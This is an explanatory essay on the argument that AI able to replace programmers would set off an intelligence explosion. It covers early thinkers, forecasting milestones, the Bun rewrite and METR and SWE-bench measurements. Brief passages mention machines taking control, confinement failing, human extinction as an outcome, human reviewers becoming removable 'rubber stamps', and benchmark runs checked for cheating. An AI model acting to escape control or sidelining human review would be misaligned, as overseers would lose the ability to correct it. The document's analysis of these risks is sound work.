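# The singularity as the point where AI can replace programmers, and what follows for everyone else

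## The singularity and the argument that programmers mark its threshold

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or steer. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point where a quantity becomes infinite and the usual equations stop working. In most accounts, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI), particularly AI that takes over the job of making better AI.

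One version of the singularity idea places the threshold at the point where AI can replace programmers. Much of the work of building AI systems is programming. If machines could do that work, they could build their own successors, which could then do everyone else's work. The argument draws on ideas developed between 1951 and 2005 by a few mathematicians and inventors, who disagreed about what would drive the change.

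### From Turing to Kurzweil

The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed the question in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel responded to a weekly guest. Turing held that a machine could learn from experience, somewhat as a child does. He thought such machines would soon surpass people because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and he expected them to take control at some stage. He also foresaw opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought this fear was probably mistaken because people would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. His argument relied on machines improving through learning and conversation rather than on one machine designing the next.

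I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers, added that step. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000. He also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that ultraintelligent machines would design all its successors.

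Good's machine surpasses people at everything before the explosion begins. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, set a lower threshold and tied it to computer scientists. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists a series of milestones, one of which is a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. Two earlier attempts at this had failed: Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, though successful in several other areas, had not found good rules of thumb for its own operation. The later milestones are a machine with roughly one person's problem-solving capacity in fields such as mathematics and science, then one that matches the whole community of computer scientists, and then one with many times that community's capacity.

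He also modelled the last step. The price of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the speed of this decline depended on the total number of human and artificial computer scientists, so an artificial community as large as the human one would cut the halving time to two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still. He started from the day when ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million. With spending of $10 million a year from then on, the size of the scientific community in his equations reached infinity after about 11 years. He wrote that such results usually show that the equations break down near that point, and settled for growth by a factor of at least 100. He listed the previous century's discoveries, from relativity and aeroplanes to fusion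 bombs and large computers, and asked the reader to imagine them all arriving in a single year. Modern models of self-accelerating research use a similar feedback loop, but mostly with better software in place of cheaper hardware.

The name came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine Omni as his first use of the idea in print. Vinge (1993) brought it to a wide public with a longer essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He told a NASA symposium that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, close interfaces between people and computers,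 and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that progress driven by a greater intelligence would be much faster and would include the creation of still greater intelligences at ever shorter intervals. Beyond that point, he argued, people would have to discard their existing models of the world.

According to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann used the word before Vinge, describing accelerating technology in a conversation as approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

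Vinge also expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs as the singularity approached, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. But he thought people might prove unable to automate the increasingly complex design work behind hardware progress. That progress would then level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful machines but no singularity.

The best-known dates for the singularity come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He arrived at these dates by extending long-run trends. According to a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum, the exponential curves behind the forecast include Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. In this picture, many technologies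 improve together, and no single profession marks the threshold.

### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest and a strong form in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

He called the first "accelerating change" and named Kurzweil among its advocates. On this view, technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and people who judge the future by their own past will expect too little change. In the strong form of the view, technological change follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

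Vinge used "singularity" to mean an event horizon, which Yudkowsky says was the term's original meaning. On this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and a future shaped by better minds would differ in kind from anything familiar. The strong form of the claim is that such a future is entirely unpredictable. For example, a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

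The singularity in Good's sense, an intelligence explosion, depends on feedback. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence helps produce better technology. Yudkowsky compared the strong form to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process grows until it reaches physical limits.

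Yudkowsky complained that people mixed the three together. Their modest forms support one another, but their strong forms are incompatible. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts Vinge, who thought no such description was possible, and Good's followers, who expect a much steeper curve to replace the old one.

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished the meanings of "singularity" slightly differently. In *The Singularity* (2010), he used the word in a moderate sense, for Good's intelligence explosion, with or without infinite speed. He set aside a loose sense, in which rapid technological change has unpredictable results, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense is based on simple arithmetic. Suppose that human-level AIs need two years to double the speed of computers. They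 then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would happen in that time. Chalmers noted that physics forbids this, though it might still allow machines to go far beyond human capacity in a short time.

Of the three schools, only the intelligence explosion requires machines that can program, and only when the minds improving themselves are AIs. Technological change can accelerate for a long time with human engineers doing all the work. Vinge's horizon requires minds beyond the human level, but he allowed that biology or better interfaces might produce them. Even the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion doesn't, in principle, require programming. Yudkowsky's own example was people with brain implants who design the next generation of implants. But when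 the mind is software, improving it is computer scientists' work, so a machine must be able to do their job to improve itself.

The confusion persists. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and also that the transition was one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. He was describing accelerating change, whereas the argument about programmers concerns an intelligence explosion. Current writers use that term for a large acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI itself, that packs years of advances into months or less. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better successors, which then do the same. In the strict sense of that term, no human takes part.

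### Why programmers

Good's reasoning starts from a machine that is better than people at everything, but Chalmers showed that the argument works with a weaker assumption. His version replaces general intelligence, a notion many researchers distrust, with two specific abilities. The first, G, must be self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. The second, H, is any ability people care about, such as doing science, that rises when G rises far enough. If people can create a system whose G exceeds their own, G will explode and H will rise with it, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban intervenes.

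Chalmers's example of G was programming ability. A system that programs better than its makers can write a system that programs better still. A given H may not grow along with G, and Chalmers thought the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He also argued that a system well below people in most respects could start the process if it could build systems better than itself, although he found it far from obvious that any such system would exist. On this reading, a machine could cross the threshold while being very bad at plumbing, diplomacy and humor.

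The clearest recent statement of this argument is AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), part of a project in which a small group of forecasters tried to predict when AI would reach certain milestones. It defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that could do every programming job that "the best AGI company engineer" does, much faster and at lower cost. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) Such a system, according to the forecast, "will likely speed up AI progress substantially". The forecast places the start of the acceleration at this milestone and the intelligence explosion later.

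Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three loops through which AI could improve AI: better software, better chip designs, and the production of more chips. The software loop has the shortest delays because each cycle requires only training a new model, whereas producing more chips requires building factories. Forethought therefore expects automation to reach the software loop first and chip production last, which is a reason to place the threshold at programmers rather than, say, engineers in chip factories. If better software alone couldn't sustain an explosion, adding improvements in chip technology might be enough.

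AI companies have made the same step a goal. Booth (2026) reported in TIME, in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are among those racing to automate AI research.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, these ideas give an argument with five premises.

1. **Machines can come to do all that programmers do.** This includes the parts of the job that lie outside typing code, such as working out what a program ought to do and finding out why it does something else.
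2. **What can replace programmers can do AI research.** Either research of this kind is largely programming, or a machine good enough for the one will have, or soon acquire, what the other requires.
3. **Automated AI research accelerates itself.** Each generation of systems speeds up the work on the next by enough to keep the process going. Chalmers called a general form of this the proportionality thesis: more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems.
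4. **The resulting systems can do all other work.** In Chalmers's terms, G carries every economically useful H along with it, including work with the hands once machines have designed suitable robots.
5. **People then lose their economic role, and with it income, power or control.** Production no longer needs human labour, a condition that writers call human obsolescence. Whether people lose their income, their political weight or their hold over the machines are separate questions, and the premise needs at least one of these losses to follow.

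Each premise depends on the one before it. Someone who rejects the second can still accept that programmers will lose their jobs, without expecting an intelligence explosion. Someone who accepts only the first three expects software to become very capable at AI research while nurses and electricians work much as before.

The early writers accepted the argument to different extents. Solomonoff accepted something close to the third premise, yet he expected people to go on making the decisions. Machines would explain each new technology in terms people could follow, and would predict the results of social policies. He said people would be foolish to use a technology they could not understand. Good made human control a condition of his argument and left open whether it would hold. Vinge thought that neither rules nor confinement would contain such machines for long, and he counted human extinction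 among the possible outcomes.

### How companies build an AI system

The second and third premises depend on what work goes into making AI. Chalmers distinguished several ways people might create a machine mind, including direct programming and machine learning. In direct programming, which he doubted would succeed, people write the whole program, perhaps with a database of facts about the world. In machine learning, they write a learning procedure and give it suitable material to learn from. The systems at issue today, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, were made using machine learning, so no programmer has written the rules by which they answer a question.

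Such a system is built around a neural network, a very long list of numbers with a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The numbers start out random, so the output is nonsense. A training program has the network predict the next word fragment in a passage of text, measures the error, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. The numbers come to encode grammar, facts and a good deal of programming skill because these improve the predictions. In a second phase, the network attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program or solving a mathematical problem. An automatic check, a person or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the numbers to favour whatever led to high scores.

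This takes four ingredients: data, code, compute and experiments. The data consists of text, images and computer code, along with tasks and ways of scoring them. Teams collect and filter it, and increasingly use AI models to generate more. The code for building the system includes the training program, the programs that clean the data, and a large body of software that spreads one calculation over thousands of chips and recovers when some of them fail. Compute is the hardware and processing time that a company uses to train AI systems, run them and do experiments. A full training run can occupy a large data centre for months, so researchers experiment with changes on small models first and estimate from the results which changes will help at full size.

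AI research and development (AI R&D) covers the ideas, code, experiments, data, training and evaluation that go into better AI. Some gains come from more compute. Others come from software progress, which means getting more capability from the same compute through better algorithms, data and training methods.

An example shows where programming fits into AI research. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training texts were in a different order. She decides how to test this and what would count as success. An engineer writes the code that reorders the texts and adapts the training program. They start a dozen small training runs, which take three days on several hundred chips. Afterwards the reordered runs look better, and the team has to judge whether the gain is real, whether a fault in the code produced it, and whether it will hold in a model a thousand times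 larger. Most ideas fail at some stage, but if the team is persuaded by this one, the change goes into the next full run and the company gets a slightly better model for the same money.

Even if an AI did every step of this kind of improvement, it would be changing the recipe for a successor, not rewriting itself while it ran. The successor would still need a new training run, with all the chips and electricity that takes.

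The example also shows the difference between two kinds of machine. An automated coder is an AI system that can do all the programming in an AI company at least as well as its best human engineers. It would do the engineer's part in minutes. An automated AI researcher can also choose the problem, design the experiment and judge the result, so the company needs no human researcher. With only an automated coder, the researcher would still have to think of the idea and decide on the fourth day whether to trust the results. With either machine, the small training runs would still take three days, minus any time that better code could save.

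## What it means to replace a programmer

People who say that AI is replacing programmers can mean anything from a change in who types the code to a company without a single human engineer. The argument about the singularity needs a machine near the far end of that range, but much of the evidence people quote for it concerns the near end. There are at least five conditions to keep apart:

1. AI writes most of a company's code.
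2. AI completes a specified programming task on its own.
3. The company needs fewer programmers than before.
4. The company needs no programmers, because it has an automated coder.
5. The company needs no researchers either, because it has an automated AI researcher.

A company "needs" a person here if the work goes better or faster with that person than it would if the company spent the same money on more computing.

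Each condition can hold without the next. AI can write most of the code while people still take part in every task. For example, a programmer might describe a small change, read the result, notice that it breaks something elsewhere and ask again. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, human review of that code has become the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

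A company may still employ as many programmers as before even if AI can finish tasks alone. If AI halves the labour that each program takes and the company then wants twice as many programs, it needs the same number of programmers. A company can also cut its staff drastically and still need some people. The Decoder reported that Anthropic considers one future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while humans keep control of the direction. An automated coder with poor judgment about research would give researchers much faster help but not replace them.

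The conditions could be met in a different order. Tools that speed up typing and searching could let a company manage with fewer programmers before AI can finish any substantial task alone.

### The definitions in use

AI 2027 sets a demanding standard for a "superhuman coder". A company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) as it has research engineers. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, whatever the area of research. A company with 100 research engineers would have 3,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer. The definition doesn't require the system to choose or rank ideas, but two of the forecasters expected the first such system to have at least the research judgment of a median researcher at a leading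 company.

The successor to that forecast, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), uses a much easier milestone, the "automated coder". The test is a thought experiment in which a present-day AI company removes all its human coders and lets the system use 5% of the compute. The system passes if the project then moves as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI.

That is a lower bar than matching the best human engineers. A system that only just met it would match an AI company's programmers working without AI. Those programmers already use AI, so the company might still get more done by keeping them. The superhuman coder could clearly replace them, because a few hundred people could add very little to the output of 90,000.

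The same model has a separate milestone for research. Its "superhuman AI researcher" must pass the coding test and also have enough "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The standard is a company whose human researchers are all as good as its best one. The system may use only 1% of the compute for this part of the work, because companies currently spend less human labour on choosing experiments than on coding. The time between the two milestones depends partly on how good the system's taste is when it takes over the coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate coding from taste, so its forecast could refer to either milestone.

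OpenAI uses similar words for something weaker. In October 2025 Altman announced two goals, an "intern-level AI research assistant" and then "a legitimate AI researcher" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says it has reached this goal. The later system could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI describes it as working under human supervision. The company could therefore announce an "automated AI researcher" while still depending on human researchers to supervise it.

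Anthropic grades tasks instead of whole systems, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* says that the AI at AL3 does large parts of the work under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an AI at AL5 that finds the problem, works out what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution. In August 2026, Anthropic placed about a quarter of its AI R&D at AL4 and none at AL5. Even if all its coding reached AL4, a person would still supervise each task.

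The definitions differ most in the work they leave to people:

| Milestone | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (AI 2027) | All coding for AI research, in enormous quantity | Choose and rank ideas |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | As much coding as the human staff without AI | Choose experiments, interpret results |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | All coding and research | Nothing the research depends on |
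| Research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined tasks, some of them several days long | Define and direct the tasks |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Research, including its own questions | Supervise |
| AL4 (Raj) | Most of one task | Give the prompt, supervise |
| AL5 (Mint) | One task, from finding the problem to deployment | Nothing |

### Compilers

By the loosest of the five conditions, machines replaced programmers decades ago. A processor can carry out only very simple instructions, called machine code, which the first programmers wrote themselves. From the 1950s, programmers could increasingly write in languages closer to algebra or English and have a program called a compiler translate the result into machine code. People at the time called this "automatic programming". Compilers now write nearly all machine code without human help.

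The number of programmers still grew, because compilers made programs so much cheaper to write that people wanted far more of them. Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist in Montreal, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that the number of application developers in the United States doubled between 2001 and 2017, while their mean salary rose by 50%. He called programmers "experts at making themselves obsolete" and saw AI as more of the same automation.

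This precedent shows that a machine can write code and complete specified tasks without making programmers unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence about what AI will do. A compiler needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and producing that statement became the programmer's job. An AI agent can start from a vague request and work out many of the details itself. Programmers could move up to more abstract work because the machines of the time couldn't do it. They can move up again only if there is further work that people do better than the machine, and employment figures that end in 2017 cannot show whether such work exists.

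### The Bun port

A more recent case comes much closer to replacement. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that makes programmers manage the computer's memory largely by hand. Mistakes in managing memory kept causing crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate it into Rust.

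*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner got Claude to do the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns in the old code into Rust, and tried the resulting rules on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran about 50 workflows, automated loops in which one copy of Claude typically wrote the code, two others checked it for faults, and another made the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies were working at once.

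Two minutes into the first full run they began interfering with one another's work, so he had the instructions changed. For most of the 11 days he monitored the output, and when something went wrong he had Claude change the workflow rather than fix the code by hand. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. When every test passed, he checked that the tests were really running and tried some commands himself. He then merged the port into Bun's main code, though he was not yet confident enough to release it.

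The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The new version introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Sumner is not neutral, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of Anthropic's unreleased models. But there is some outside evidence that the Rust port works. Sumner wrote that recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, run on it, and Willison (2026) checked his own copy and found a Bun version number higher than that of the latest regular release.

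If Sumner's estimate is right, 11 days of one person's attention replaced roughly 750 working days, or three engineers for a year. Yet no programmer lost work, because the team would never have done the job by hand. They would have kept fixing the crashes one at a time.

The task was also unusually well specified. The old program defined almost everything the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks tested whether it did. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely wrote that to repeat the feat, a company would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work.

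AI 2027 listed the gaps between good benchmark scores and a superhuman coder. One was the ability to do month-long projects in software of more than 500,000 lines, with clear instructions and tests to work against. The Bun port was a project of that size, but one success is little evidence that a system would manage it four times in five, as the forecast required. The next gap was the ability to do the same without tests, from only a vague description of what the project should deliver. The port is no evidence that AI has closed that gap, because the AI had a complete program to copy and a way to check the copy.

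### Deciding what to build and answering for it

Sumner wrote almost none of the new code, but he decided that the port was worth trying. He chose to translate everything at once and to copy the old structure instead of improving it, and he decided when to trust the result. The agents replaced him if a programmer is someone who writes code, but not if the job is to work out what a program should do and make sure that it does it. He was still doing that job, and doing far more of it per day.

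People would still make some of these decisions even with an automated coder. OpenAI reports that people there set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. An automated coder could do all the programming without making any of those decisions. But it would have to make the many smaller decisions within each project, such as what a loosely worded request implies or whether a passing test checks the right thing. If engineers still have to make these smaller decisions, the company still needs programmers, even if nobody types any code.

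Responsibility makes replacement harder to define. A company may keep an engineer to approve each change because customers or a court want someone to answer for it, even if that engineer adds nothing to the work. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when agents work too fast for them to check. The company would still nominally employ a human programmer, but the system would be doing all the programming.

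The singularity argument depends on whether the work would go differently without the human engineer. An engineer who catches serious mistakes is still doing part of the job. One who approves everything after a day's delay only slows the work down, and a company in a race has a reason to remove that delay. An academic interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected that once AI can run complete research cycles, humans will limit the speed of the whole process and companies will try to remove them "by all means".

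### A threshold or a gradual handover

Daniel O'Connell, a co-founder of the AI testing firm EquiStamp, doubts that there is a threshold. "There's no single point", he told Cybernews, only more and more places where computers generate all the code. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere in 2025, and 17 also expected a gradual path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of the research while people direct it, and finally does the whole research cycle. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the figure is a poor guide to how common the view is.

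If the handover is gradual, it may make more sense to measure how much AI speeds up work than whether it replaces people. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines levels of AI by how much they accelerate AI R&D labour once people have had perhaps six months to adapt to them. A system could reach a high level on this scale without completely replacing anyone.

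A gradual handover can still have a sudden effect. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of the work in almost no time, people do the rest at their old speed, and the tasks must be done one after another. The whole process runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as it did without AI. It runs twice as fast with half the work automated, ten times as fast at 90%, fifty times at 98% and a hundred times at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the speed, just as automating the first half did. Once AI does all the work, human speed no longer limits the process.

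This sharp rise disappears if something other than human work also takes time. If waiting for experiments takes up 20% of the original process and AI cannot shorten it, automating all the human work makes the process only five times as fast. The process is already about 4.8 times as fast when people still do 1% of the original work, so automating that last 1% adds little speed. Whether replacing programmers marks a threshold therefore depends partly on how much of AI research is spent waiting for computers.

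If the handover is gradual throughout, research should speed up steadily as AI takes over more tasks, people should intervene less often over time, and no year should stand out. If there is a threshold, AI could do most of the work for some time with only a modest effect on the overall pace, because people still slow down each cycle. The pace would then jump when a company no longer needed them. Before that point, the evidence could look much the same in either case. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that it may be hard to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

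O'Connell compares the process to chess. At first the best people beat the best computers. Then, for a brief period, a person and a computer together were strongest, and eventually people could no longer compete. In the middle period, a machine may play better than any person but better still with a person's help, so human experts remain useful. Similarly, a system could pass the AI Futures Project's test for an automated coder while engineers working with it still got better results than it could alone.

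Chess also suggests a test, which is to compare how well a machine does the same work alone and with a good engineer, to see whether the engineer still helps. The comparison is easy in chess because the rules are fixed and games have clear results. It is harder in programming, where the engineer may improve the work but also delay it. A company that cares mainly about speed might drop its engineers while they could still improve the work.

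## How much programming machines now do

Most evidence of how well machines program comes from short, well-defined tasks that a computer can score. Evidence from real work is messier, and includes what project maintainers accept, how much code AI writes inside companies, how much more work developers finish with its help, and whether employers still hire developers. AI's effect generally looks smaller in measures that are closer to finished products.

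### Tasks timed against people

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

To measure how long each task takes a person, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average on which one very slow person has little effect. An AI model then gets much the same instructions, with tools for writing and running programs, and attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier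 AI Models*, a program scores the results and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

METR then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*:

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The formula gives ½ when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds in two thirds of its attempts at one-hour tasks and one third of its attempts at four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less.

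A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average over tasks of about that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires don't know the code beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less.

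The horizon has grown very quickly. In the table below, the values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
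|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
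| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | not meaningful |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In METR's January figures it doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards, and every 89 days from 2024. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was much too conservative.

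The last rows of the table are the least reliable. A curve can show where a model starts to fail only if the model fails enough tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's collection, 31 would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The strongest models solve nearly all the shorter tasks, so their horizon depends on a few long ones whose lengths are mostly estimated. For this reason, Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

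Errors in the human times affect the individual horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles the length of every task doubles every model's horizon but does not change the growth rate. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the resulting error might change the trend, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

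Each doubling may also represent a different amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, the early rise from GPT-4 looks more impressive on the chart than it was, and the more recent growth is better evidence of progress.

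In November 2026 METR extended the measurement to much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

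### From passing tests to accepted code

METR wrote or selected its tasks so that a computer could score them. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and Chicago published in 2023, is closer to ordinary programming. It gives a model a real problem reported in an open-source project, along with the project's code as it stood then. A solution counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the human programmer's fix. The best model at the time solved about 2% of the problems. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 problems that people had checked. By late 2025, the best models solved more than 80% of them.

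In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier. Models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the test writers wanted to check one particular repair, often after a long discussion that the model never sees, so a different repair may fail even though it solves the problem.

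Tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined this with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, or proposed code changes, for three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Five models wrote them, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each one.

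Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of those. METR adjusted the AI results for this, so that a raw acceptance rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

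Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Newer Claude models made fewer serious mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but this result depended on which models METR included.

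The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The finding is better evidence about what a benchmark score means. A model that solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified cannot take over 80% of a maintainer's repairs, at least not without someone to review its work and send some of it back.

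### Inside the companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on work from their own staff. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents' unassisted success rate on real tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% to 46%. The rate for inference code, the software that runs finished models, was 25%.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such figures are a serious problem for forecasts based on time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculated how long a real task can be if the agent is to succeed 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests in OpenAI's data. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, and extrapolations to later models are higher. Naam calculates that these extrapolations are 33 times too high for OpenAI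 and 41 times too high for Google.

Part of the gap was predictable, because METR's tasks come with everything needed to do them and METR times people who are new to the code. A specialist who knows a project might be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR would call ten hours long could take them one hour. Naam accepts this but points out that the gap is much larger than tenfold.

However, the choice of 80% makes the gap look especially large. OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of several hours, so their success rate must fall quite slowly as tasks get longer. They also fail at many short tasks. This suggests that length is a poor measure of how hard real work is for them, and that many failures have other causes, such as not knowing facts about the project that a colleague would know. If so, an agent that can do much longer tasks may still be unreliable at short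 ones.

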